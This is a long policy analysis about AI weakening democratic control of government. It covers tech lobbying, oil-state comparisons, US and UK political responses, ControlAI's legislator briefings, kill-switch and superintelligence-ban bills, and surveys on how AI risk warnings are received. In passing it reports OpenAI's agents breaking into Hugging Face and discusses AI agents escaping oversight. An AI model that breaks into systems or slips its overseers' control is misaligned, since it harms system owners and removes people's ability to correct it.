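A ratio of 8.7 to 1 is also less unusual than it sounds. Spotlight on Corruption's *Levelling the playing field* (2025) reports that business outnumbered charities and consumer groups by 23 to 1 in meetings with ministers and senior officials at six economic departments. The two counts use different categories, so they don't show that AI policy is more balanced, but they suggest that the imbalance has more to do with how British government works than with AI.

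The true number of contacts is higher, because political advisers don't have to declare their meetings. Eastern Eye's *Starmer adviser Varun Chandra met US tech firms in private talks* describes 16 undisclosed meetings between the prime minister's chief business adviser and executives from six large technology companies over twelve months.

These figures are mainly useful as evidence of what ministers hear about. They don't show that lobbying changed a decision, and meeting companies is part of a minister's job. But many of the companies were selling something. City AM's *Peter Kyle hits back at claims Labour is too close to Big Tech* reports that Kyle, then the technology secretary, invited technology firms to bring their best ideas and prices in return for "access to the biggest client in the country". It puts the public sector's annual spending on digital infrastructure at £21 billion.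 Ministries can lose their expertise without any salesman arguing that they should, because ministers hear every week what the software can do and rarely hear from anyone who has thought about what happens when the department depends on it.

Companies also try to influence rules directly. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* reports that one of the industry's most common methods was to spread the idea that regulation stifles innovation. The industry isn't united against oversight, though, and by September 2026 the heads of several leading companies were asking for more of it. They wanted governments to slow the development of the most powerful systems, but they weren't asking them to buy less AI.

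### The comparison with oil states

Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state living on AI profits would neglect its citizens. Oil states are the nearest thing to a test of this prediction. Their rulers need to collect less tax, and they can afford generous subsidies and a large security force.

The evidence that oil harms democracy is good but disputed. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income and several other factors. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such comparisons mix up the effects of oil with those of other differences between countries. They followed countries over much longer periods, compared each with its own past, and found little sign that oil had made any of them less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied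 that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries and began to keep most of the profit.

If that reply is right, a state would come to resemble an oil state only by capturing a large share of the profits from AI. If the profits stayed with private companies, the government would be short of money, and the companies, rather than the government, would no longer need the public.

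Norway is the standard counterexample. It had a constitution from 1814 and universal suffrage from 1913, but didn't find large quantities of oil until 1969. More than fifty years later, it is still one of the world's most democratic countries. It saves its oil revenue in a fund and aims to spend only about 3% of the fund's value each year, so Norwegians still pay high taxes. Britain, Canada and the Netherlands were also democracies when they found large reserves of oil or gas, and they still are. Oil therefore seems to do more to keep dictatorships in place than to bring down established democracies. Venezuela is a reason for caution, because it had plenty of oil and held competitive elections for four decades after 1958, but later lost them.

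Today's rich democracies had elections and courts before they had AI, just as Norway had them before it had oil. But Norway's example tests only part of the argument, because its government came to need less of its citizens' money while still needing their work. Norwegians still staffed the hospitals, the army and the tax office, and a strike by them would have hurt the government.

Kuwait's citizens pay no personal income tax, and foreigners do most of the work in the private sector. Kuwaitis live comfortably, many of them on state salaries. They had an elected parliament that could question ministers, until the emir dissolved it in May 2024 and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. This looks much like relative disempowerment, since people kept their incomes but lost much of their say. It also counts against the idea that a state that doesn't need its people will let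 them go hungry. But the ruling family was in power long before the country produced oil, so oil can't fully explain this loss of political power.

These cases make the oil-state comparison a reasonable argument for deciding early who controls AI revenue, while voters are still in a strong position. They don't support a forecast that democracies will fail.

### President Trump's change of tone

President Trump has himself made the comparison with oil, as a compliment. He described data centres as the "oil of the next 20, 25 years" in a call to the head of the chipmaker Nvidia on 14 September 2026, according to Financial Express' *‘Fear plays into China’s hands’* (2026). In posts the same day that called AI's dangers a hoax, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*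 (2026) also reports his argument that only China was happy about the campaign against AI.

Trump soon gave the subject some attention. He called the companies' voluntary accord to police themselves "morally binding". On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", named after Trump's preferred term for AI. Its main task was to keep the United States in the lead. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton said, as quoted in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task force* (2026).

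The task force's remit goes beyond that slogan. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the task force has 120 days to advise the president on the risks of AI, including risks to civil liberties, and on the dangers of regulating too much. It may also consider whether AI laboratories should have a legal duty to report security breaches.

In early November, Reuters quoted Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

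Within ten weeks, the president had gone from denying the danger to conceding that there was something to manage, and had assigned several senior officials to think about it. In the stages of government attention, this counts as public recognition and a place on the agenda, with some staff. His opposition to binding rules and the aim of staying ahead of China hardly changed. It is hard to say what changed his tone, but the company leaders' warnings probably helped, and the midterm elections on 3 November may have too. The Indian Express' *‘A sick conspiracy’* (2026) describes voters who were worried about jobs, children's education and data centres near their homes.

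He didn't mention people handing over decisions voluntarily. Scott Kupor, a member of the task force, would be well placed to raise the subject because he runs the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's personnel department. He could find out how many federal employees can still do the work their software does. The reported list of topics doesn't include that question.

### Who inside a government has reason to listen

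Despite these incentives, warning governments may still be useful, because a government is made up of people with conflicting interests, and many of them would lose influence well before a president or prime minister did.

Legislators are the clearest case, because they can control a ministry only if its officials can explain what it is doing. If software drafts the policy, the minister's speech and the answers to parliamentary questions, a committee can hold many hearings and still learn very little. Some legislators are already defending their position. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised Trump's task force for lacking a lasting strategy with authority from Congress. Her criticism may have been partisan, but insisting on that authority would also keep more people involved in the decision.

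Judges have a similar interest. In many countries a court can overturn an official decision if the ministry can't give proper reasons for it. If courts enforced this rule strictly, ministries would have to keep people who understand the work. But courts can act only when somebody brings a case, and claimants who are granted benefits don't sue.

Senior officials stand to lose their staff and eventually their own purpose. They know best what a department can no longer do, but ministers may think they are warning about it only to protect jobs. Ministers can't dismiss opposition parties' concerns so easily, because those parties hope to run the departments themselves. A party that has promised to change the benefit rules, for example, will need officials who still know how to do it.

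Each of these groups also has reasons to go along with automation. Legislators from the governing party usually support their ministers, and busy judges and officials like software that clears a backlog. At most, some people in every government have a selfish reason to care about gradual disempowerment, and a warning will probably have more effect on them than on the minister who has just announced the savings from automation.

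### When an alarmed government takes too much power

A government that did take the warning seriously could make things worse, because the simplest way to keep AI under human control is to give that control to very few people. At the 2025 hearing, Representative Ritchie Torres wanted the United States to pursue dominance in AI with the urgency of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. A state that ran such a project would own systems capable of replacing its soldiers, analysts and clerks, and most people would have no control over the few who controlled those systems.

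Trump's remark about a strong president has the same weakness. If one person is the guardrail, everyone else depends on that person's judgement and good intentions. Trump cited his administration's treatment of Anthropic as proof that the arrangement worked. ABC News reports that the government temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models and that the Pentagon tried to label the company a security risk. Both actions may have been justified. But a president with the power to ban dangerous models could also ban a model because its maker refused a request, and outsiders would struggle to tell which had happened.

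Secrecy adds to the problem. Under Beall's classified testing programme, only the president and a few members of Congress would learn how controllable the most advanced systems were, and voters would have to trust their account. Trump's task force is to consult consumers, religious groups and public interest groups, but it reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton to Lead Federal AI Task Force* (2026).

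If governments didn't regulate AI, power would still be concentrated, in a few unelected companies. Any rule those companies opposed would need an authority strong enough to enforce it. The sensible concern is therefore what kind of power a government takes. An agency that can order a company to stop using a system, subject to court review, gains much less power than one that can take over the system and run it. An emergency power that lapses after ninety days unless the legislature renews it is safer than a permanent one.

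Keeping trained staff in every ministry would hardly concentrate power, because the ability to run the state would stay spread among thousands of officials.

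## Briefing legislators one at a time

Legislators are an obvious group to warn about gradual disempowerment, because they lose influence early if ministries stop understanding their own decisions. No campaign has tried to brief them on it systematically. But the campaign group ControlAI has run such briefings in Britain on a related danger, human extinction caused by superintelligence. Its results are the best evidence of how much one-to-one briefings can achieve when a warning about AI is unfamiliar.

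### How the method works

In their review of the campaign, lgonza and a co-author describe a funnel in which campaigners ask a little more of the legislator at each step.

1. Cold contact: staff write to legislators they have never met. ControlAI began in December 2024 with no contacts in Parliament.
2. Briefing: a policy adviser explains the risk, in person or online.
3. Signature: the adviser asks the legislator to sign a short statement.
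4. Public statement: the legislator backs the campaign openly, and ControlAI puts their name on its website.
5. Parliamentary action: supporters speak in debates, propose amendments or introduce a bill, often with ControlAI's help in drafting.

By 5 May 2026, after 16 months, 125 legislators had signed. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. ControlAI had between 9 and 15 staff, but only about three worked on briefing UK legislators. They held more than 160 meetings, including one with the prime minister's office. About 48.5% of the politicians they met who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting.

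That is a high rate for a subject most of them knew little about, but it applies only to people who had agreed to a meeting. It also can't account for all the signatures. If staff held 160 meetings, each with a different politician who hadn't yet signed, a rate of 48.5% would produce about 78. Most of the other 47 probably signed by email or before their meeting started, so the conversion rate doesn't include them. ControlAI's British subscribers also sent politicians over 10,000 emails, which brought in an estimated five to ten of the signatures.

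The campaign gained nearly eight signatures a month until May, but growth seems to have slowed since then. At the end of July, Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, still put the total at more than 125. *Superintelligent AI*, the main page of ControlAI's website, gave the same figure in August. Because the figure is rounded, there may be new signatures it doesn't show. It may also include people who have left office, because Scotland and Wales elected new parliaments two days after the May count.

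### Faster than other campaigns?

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient. The closest match is Zero Hour, a small group that has asked MPs and peers to back a climate and nature bill since 2020. It won over 246 of them in about five and a half years, or 45 a year, while ControlAI gained 94 legislators a year. But all of Zero Hour's supporters sit at Westminster. If ControlAI's devolved legislators are left out too, its rate falls to about 70 a year.

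ControlAI was still faster, and its subject was harder, since Parliament had passed a climate law and a net zero target before Zero Hour began. However, campaigns tend to win their most sympathetic supporters first, so comparing ControlAI's first 16 months with Zero Hour's average over five years favors ControlAI.

The Big Ask, which Friends of the Earth launched in 2005, did better than ControlAI on most measures. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion calling for a climate law. That is about 118 MPs a year, compared with roughly 35 for ControlAI. Signing such a motion commits an MP to little, and the Big Ask had between 10 and 20 people working on Parliament. But the government announced a climate bill 18 months after the launch, and the Climate Change Act became law in November 2008. ControlAI can make a good case that it achieved a lot with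 three people, but a weaker case that it did so unusually quickly.

The comparison comes from the same review as the count of ministers' meetings, so the writers' declared links to ControlAI matter here too. ControlAI also supplied some of the data. The writers chose the eight campaigns and judged for themselves how new each subject was and how much each campaign asked of politicians, so their ranking is less reliable than the counts it uses.

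Even an accurate count is weak evidence of what signatories will do. Some may have understood the briefing well, and others may have signed to be agreeable. Nobody knows how many would defy their party in a vote. About 46 MPs had signed by May, but only 11 MPs, who may not all have been signatories, put their names to the amendment that ControlAI helped write. Most signatories are backbenchers, and ControlAI had about one recorded meeting with ministers in a period when the AI industry had hundreds.

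### What the legislators signed

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* has three short paragraphs. The first reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The second contrasts specialised AI, which is said to "boost growth, innovation, and public services", with superintelligent systems, which "would compromise national and global security". The third asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems.

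Signatories to the statement accept that eminent people have warned of extinction, but don't have to say how likely it is. The statement also doesn't ask for a ban on superintelligence, although ControlAI wants one. This careful wording probably helped it attract people as far apart as John McDonnell, on the left of the Labour Party, and Sir Desmond Swayne, on the right of the Conservatives.

The statement does not address gradual disempowerment. The software in an automated benefits office is specialised AI that speeds up a public service, which the statement counts as a good thing. A minister could sign the statement and automate a whole department without contradicting it. The 125 signatures are therefore evidence that legislators will listen to a warning about AI, but not that any of them worry about gradually losing influence.

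### Debates in Parliament

MPs debated AI safety in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber, on 10 December 2025. ControlAI can't take much credit for it. According to the transcript on Westminster Brief, Iqbal Mohamed, who opened the debate, thanked a different campaign group, PauseAI, for help in preparing, while people from ControlAI watched from the public gallery. Several MPs asked for an AI bill, but the minister, Kanishka Narayan, would not commit to one.

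ControlAI's influence is easier to see in the Lords, which held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. In the debate on 8 January, which followed MI5's warning about autonomous AI, Lord Fairfax thanked ControlAI for its support with the opening speech, and Baroness Ritchie thanked its advisers for their briefings (Hansard, 2026). Nine of the twelve peers who spoke before the minister replied are on ControlAI's list of supporters, though some may have signed after the debate.

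Fairfax asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international ban. Lord Leong, replying for the government, agreed to none of these. He pointed to the work of the AI Security Institute and said regulators should deal with most AI at the point where people use it. The next month Lord Hunt, another signatory, took the case outside Parliament in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, which urged Britain to lead an international pause.

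### The emergency shutdown power

On 18 March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill to protect essential services from cyber attacks. The amendment would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or many lives. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says that the group worked with Sobel on the amendment, and that it could have put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time.

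The Commons completed its main debates on the bill in June and sent it to the Lords without the power. In early September Lord Clement-Jones, also a signatory, proposed a similar power there. The government rejected the idea on 11 September. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", and that blocking models at home would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. That is a good objection if the dangerous system is running abroad, but a weaker one if it is running in a British data centre, which is the case Sobel's amendment was written for.

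The government then proposed a narrower measure, an amendment of 19 October that would help officials find out how cyber incidents involving AI happen (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thought it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. But Miller, in *Cyber security*, thought it barely addressed the problem, because it allows officials to gather information only after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When MPs debated the bill in late November, one asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, and he said he might have to write to her.

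In line with Kingdon's account of policy windows, ControlAI's supporters had a proposal ready months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The break-in opened such a window, but the government used it for its own clause. Miller says many people see the break-in as the reason for the clause. The earlier briefings may have made the clause easier to pass, but there is no direct evidence of that.

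The clause applies only after an incident. Clerks who have stopped checking a system's decisions could fit the phrase "loss of oversight", but an office that approves everything may never have an incident. Miller also argues that an office cannot lose oversight if it never had any.

### Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence

On 8 September Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. The bill would make developing superintelligence a crime, with sentences of up to life in prison for individuals. Companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of their worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The government would have to monitor computing power and work towards an international ban.

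ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as any AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Parliament and the courts are not on the list. Even if "displace" covers a government slowly handing its work to AI, the system must also be capable of seriously damaging national security, so software that decides benefit claims correctly would not qualify.

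Another part of the draft comes close to covering passive loss of control. It treats an AI system as acting independently if a person's involvement is only "nominal or perfunctory", which fits the role of a clerk with 72 seconds to approve each decision well. The bill applies this test only to dangerous abilities, such as hacking or acquiring money, but a different law could apply it to decisions about benefits or visas.

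Sobel's bill is unlikely to become law. It is a private member's bill, introduced by a backbencher rather than the government, and such bills very rarely pass, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. On the day Sobel introduced it, the government said it would not support a ban because a ban was not the right approach, though Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that it was exploring narrower measures. A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill, but the government did not change its position (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave 13 November as the date for the bill's second reading, the first full debate on its principles, and predicted that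 it would get little further. The bill had not become law by early December.

ControlAI has helped bring superintelligence to two stages of government attention, public recognition in Parliament and a place on its agenda, but has not achieved binding action. The letter to Burnham is still a better sign of commitment than the earlier signatures, because its signatories asked for a specific law that the government had already refused to support.

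### Canada and the United States

In Canada, one member of ControlAI's staff met 100 legislators in about nine months. lgonza and the co-author credit those meetings with several hearings on superintelligence. By August 2026, more than 30 Canadian legislators supported the campaign, which in Canada asks for a ban. If most of them were persuaded in the meetings, the success rate was lower than in Britain, perhaps because the campaign asked for less there.

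In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress and aides in more than 90 congressional offices over a similar period. A busy member may rely on an aide's advice, but a meeting with an aide doesn't show that the member has heard the argument. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's founder, Miotti, says the group has also shared a draft ban with offices in both parties. The proposed bans before Congress remain in committee.

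*What Washington Says About AGI* used one AI model to search for public statements on AI by every member of Congress and another to score them. It found roughly 20 members who took artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, seriously. For 151 members, it found no substantial statements about AI. The scores were noisy, although the writer checked many of the quotations and found few errors.

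About a third of the members the survey names as taking advanced AI seriously were mainly or only concerned about losing a race with China, rather than about safety. Senator Chris Murphy, who was not in that group, focused more on lost jobs and AI's effect on people's spiritual lives, which comes closest to a concern about gradual change. The survey measured what politicians said in public, which may differ from what they believe or how they vote. The total is probably higher now, because the survey predates the alarms of summer 2026 and the November elections, which Lau and colleagues report gave Democrats majorities in both chambers.

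### What legislators said about gradual loss

Nobody used the term "gradual disempowerment" in the Westminster Hall debate or in the Lords on 8 January, but several speakers described parts of the idea. Baroness Kidron came closest, warning that "long before any dramatic accident or attack", Britain risked depending on foreign technology that the state could neither inspect nor stop using. She said AI would escape human control because people had designed systems for which "no one is responsible", not because it suddenly became clever.

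Other peers raised narrower points. Baroness Bennett, sceptical of human-level AI, warned that people treat a computer's judgement as infallible or prefer it to human experience, a tendency known as automation bias. Clement-Jones asked the government to guard against deskilling. In the Commons, Neil Duncan-Jordan worried that a handful of companies were making decisions about humanity's future without democratic input. He proposed a levy on firms that replace large numbers of workers with AI, because the state would lose income tax and national insurance. He did not mention that a state might also listen less to people whose taxes it no longer needs. The Conservative spokesman, Ben Spencer, said that AI must always be "the agent and never the principal".

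The most useful example, meant partly as a joke, was the Labour MP Mark Sewards, who had let a local company build an AI version of him to answer constituents' questions. He read thousands of transcripts himself, found that checking them took more work than the system saved, and shut it down. He kept full control, but a ministry that wanted to save time would have to check less of the output.

Much of the concern about dependence was about dependence on American companies. Leong answered Kidron by pointing to about £500 million for a unit supporting British AI firms. Baroness Berger, who leads the superintelligence campaign in the Lords, told Ahmed that success would include serious investment in British AI. In October Narayan called dependence on foreign AI a question of "democratic power", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. A British supplier would be easier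 for the government to regulate, but a ministry could lose its expertise by relying on British software just as easily as by relying on American software.

MPs have voted on this narrower concern. On 16 June the Commons voted 255 to 77 against a clause requiring the government to publish a strategy on foreign interference and reliance on foreign technology in important networks, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

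### Could the method work for gradual disempowerment?

Getting meetings would probably not be the main difficulty, since ControlAI got them for a stranger subject and MPs already deal with constituents who can't get a government decision explained. It would be sensible to approach Kidron, Clement-Jones and Duncan-Jordan first, because all three support ControlAI's campaign and have already raised parts of the problem.

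Briefing legislators on gradual disempowerment would be harder than briefing them on extinction risk. Mohamed in Westminster Hall and three peers in the Lords cited the statement in which the heads of leading AI companies and famous scientists compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Citing it let politicians with no technical background raise an alarming idea without having to defend it themselves. No statement about gradual disempowerment is as short and widely endorsed, so an adviser would have to explain how it would happen, and a sceptical MP could reasonably ask why votes would stop mattering.

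Almost any legislator would sign a statement that people should stay in control of government, so the signature would mean very little. A useful statement has to include something a legislator might refuse, such as spending money on trained staff whom a ministry doesn't currently need.

Gradual disempowerment offers no single thing to ban, and this matters most at the last step. Miotti argues that only a prohibition on superintelligence will address the risk of extinction, and that slowing the path to it would do nothing about that risk. A prohibition is easy to explain and would directly affect a small number of companies. Gradual disempowerment would come from thousands of separate decisions to buy or rely on software, many of them good ones. No minister would agree to ban those decisions, because a ban would deprive people of faster and sometimes better services.

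A campaign on gradual disempowerment could ask for a legal duty instead of a ban. Greenhouse gases also come from countless ordinary activities, and the Big Ask succeeded by asking for a law that bound the government to reduce the total. The duty could be, for example, that every department using AI to decide claims must keep enough trained people to decide them without it. Supporters could propose this as an amendment to a bill on welfare or public spending, as Sobel did with the cyber bill. Emissions are measured in tonnes, but there is no agreed unit for a department's ability to manage without AI, so the law would need a rougher measure, such as the number of caseworkers who had decided claims unaided during the past year.

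The government would probably resist a duty that reduced the savings from automation, so legislators could start with written questions, which don't need the government's support. An MP could ask each department how many of its staff could still do the work if its AI systems were switched off, and ask again a year later. Some departments would probably reply that they don't hold the information, which would be a reason to require them to collect it.

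## How the warning is worded, and what surveys show

An adviser with half an hour to brief a legislator has to choose which danger to raise first. ControlAI starts with human extinction. Someone warning about gradual disempowerment could do the same, since people who had lost all influence might eventually lose their lives too. They could also start with machines escaping control, lost jobs or the loss of self-government. Each wording suggests a different task for the government.

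| Wording | The warning in one sentence | What it suggests a government should do |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | AI could one day kill everyone. | Ban or pause the most powerful systems |
| Machines escaping control | AI systems could stop obeying the people who run them. | Test systems before release and keep the power to shut them down |
| Lost jobs | AI could do your job for less than you can live on. | Pay for retraining, support incomes, perhaps tax automation |
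| Loss of self-government | Software could end up making the decisions we elect people to make, with nobody left who could take them back. | Keep trained people in public offices and make sure they can overrule the software |

Only the wording about self-government describes gradual disempowerment directly. A government could ban superintelligence, test every model and retrain every redundant lorry driver, and still end up with a benefits office where no clerk knew the rules. But that wording is also the longest and the hardest to picture, so an adviser may be tempted to use one of the others.

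### A message test in which extinction came last

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 people in the United States, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Respondents saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the strongest and the weakest. Each person did this 15 times, so each message appeared about 3,500 times. The aim was to find out which messages would make people act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

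Messages about jobs did best on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk did worst. Most demographic groups ranked existential risk last or second to last, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth of six.

This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, which stops them from rating everything as very important. But the scores are only relative, so they can't show how many people any message would persuade to sign something, and the test has no effect size in the usual sense.

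Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which had already published research on how to interest the public in AI's risks. Their co-authors come from Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They want governments to prevent catastrophes from AI, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction messages to fail, but they were testing a strategy they already favoured. Three messages is also a small sample for a theme, and a single line about AI as a therapist did badly enough to pull down the average for mental health.

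None of the six themes was self-government. Inequality is probably the closest, and people tended to pick it as one of the weaker messages.

### What people believe and what they act on

Politico polled 2,064 American adults from 13 to 15 September 2026, just after Anthropic staff had warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, in Romanian, reports that in a follow-up poll more than half of adults in Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany also saw at least a moderate risk.

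These polls show that the idea of extinction is no longer strange to most people. They don't overturn the message test, because people can believe a warning without acting on it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in late May and early June. 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't name AI, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and did name AI. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, hardly more than the 6% among all voters. The poll came before the summer's alarms, so AI may have moved up since then.

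Support for a remedy depends heavily on the options a pollster offers. When Politico offered a pause or continued development, 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published two weeks later, offered four options. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Quoting only the Politico figure to a minister would overstate public support for a halt.

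The Quinnipiac poll also casts some doubt on the wording about machines escaping control. In the poll, 73% of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about autonomous agents. The poll was taken two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Although jobs came out ahead in the 2025 test, warning about them may not be a strong way to get people to act. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an invented politician's statement that AI and automation would destroy jobs and make working conditions worse. Others read an optimistic statement, a balanced one or nothing. Of those who read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene.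 The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, but it didn't make people more willing to sign a petition. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 respondents again about two months later, the effect on their policy views had disappeared.

About 43% of all respondents said they would sign one of the petitions, but only about 3% did. The 2025 message test relied on what people said would make them act, so it may not predict what they would do either. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people rarely connected the threat to their jobs with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Battiston and colleagues showed people only one statement, though, and a campaign that repeated its message for years might do better.

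### An evening at Harvard

A longer explanation may change more minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience at a Harvard event on 11 March 2026, taken before and after about an hour of talk, conversation and questions. The speaker, Soares, co-wrote the book the event was about, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. Kestin, who works at Harvard, put counterarguments to him.

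The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, and the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it. Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

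People who attend an evening event about a book with that title aren't typical. Even before the talk, their median estimate was about ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Half of the roughly 180 attendees didn't complete both surveys. The rest took the second survey right after the event, when some may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker, and nobody surveyed them again.

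The results suggest that an hour's explanation can shift the views of newcomers who are willing to listen. This is mildly encouraging for anyone briefing legislators, most of whom are newcomers. But the question combined extinction and disempowerment, so the answers don't show how many people were worried about losing influence rather than dying. Soares's talk was about extinction, so most respondents probably had that in mind.

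### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics think warnings about extinction draw attention away from harm AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) examines an editorial in the journal *Nature* that told people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A House of Lords committee likewise called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

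*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and the rest in Britain. Participants read five headlines about either existential risk, immediate harms or AI's benefits, and a control group read none. In two of the experiments, the existential headlines raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people still considered more likely than a catastrophe.

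One exception came from the second experiment, where people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it didn't reappear in the larger third experiment. On balance, the experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about bias or lost jobs, at least straight afterwards.

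People can worry about two dangers at once, but a parliamentary committee can hold only one hearing at a time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, likewise accepts that the experiments are evidence against one danger distracting individuals from another, but says they don't settle what happens to agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

For gradual disempowerment, the bigger worry is that attention to AI systems that disobey could crowd out attention to people who stop checking the systems that do as they're told. Hoes and Gilardi didn't test that. The bills in Congress in 2026 give some reason for concern, because the parts about loss of control dealt mostly with malfunctions. But without warnings about rogue agents, legislators might have ignored loss of control entirely.

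### What carries over from the public to officials

In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected local officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, and support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74% overall and from 43% to 68% among Republicans.

More than half of the officials expected AI to increase threats to American democracy. When Hatz and colleagues asked about remedies, 76% thought retraining would help, while 58% opposed a universal basic income. Stricter requirements for AI in judicial decisions, which come closer to protecting self-government, were favoured by 55%. About half felt they knew too little to make decisions about AI.

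These answers are now dated, and they came from county, city and township officials rather than members of Congress. Today they are mainly useful as a sign of what politicians favor when they know little about a problem, in this case retraining, which is familiar, popular and hard to object to.

ControlAI's more recent briefings suggest that the public's ranking of messages may not carry over to politicians. The extinction message did worst in the message test, yet nearly half of the uncommitted British politicians who met ControlAI signed its statement. A politician in a meeting can ask questions, and signing a statement is a small commitment. Officials also don't need a warning to be about their own lives, because their job is to deal with other people's problems.

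Public opinion still affects officials indirectly. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when voters give an issue low priority, policy depends mainly on elites and institutions, including the technology lobby. An adviser could therefore use one wording to persuade a minister and another to persuade the minister's voters, as long as both lead to the same request.

### The wording that nobody seems to have tested

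No published experiment appears to have tested a message about gradual disempowerment against the other wordings. The closest evidence comes from surveys on related subjects.

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that fewer than 6% of Americans disagreed with requiring schools to disclose when AI evaluates students. This suggests people care who makes decisions about them, even when nobody has been harmed. A survey by Clearer Thinking, which makes online tools for better reasoning, lists "ceding of more and more control to AIs" separately from superintelligence and explains it in one line, as a pollster could also do.

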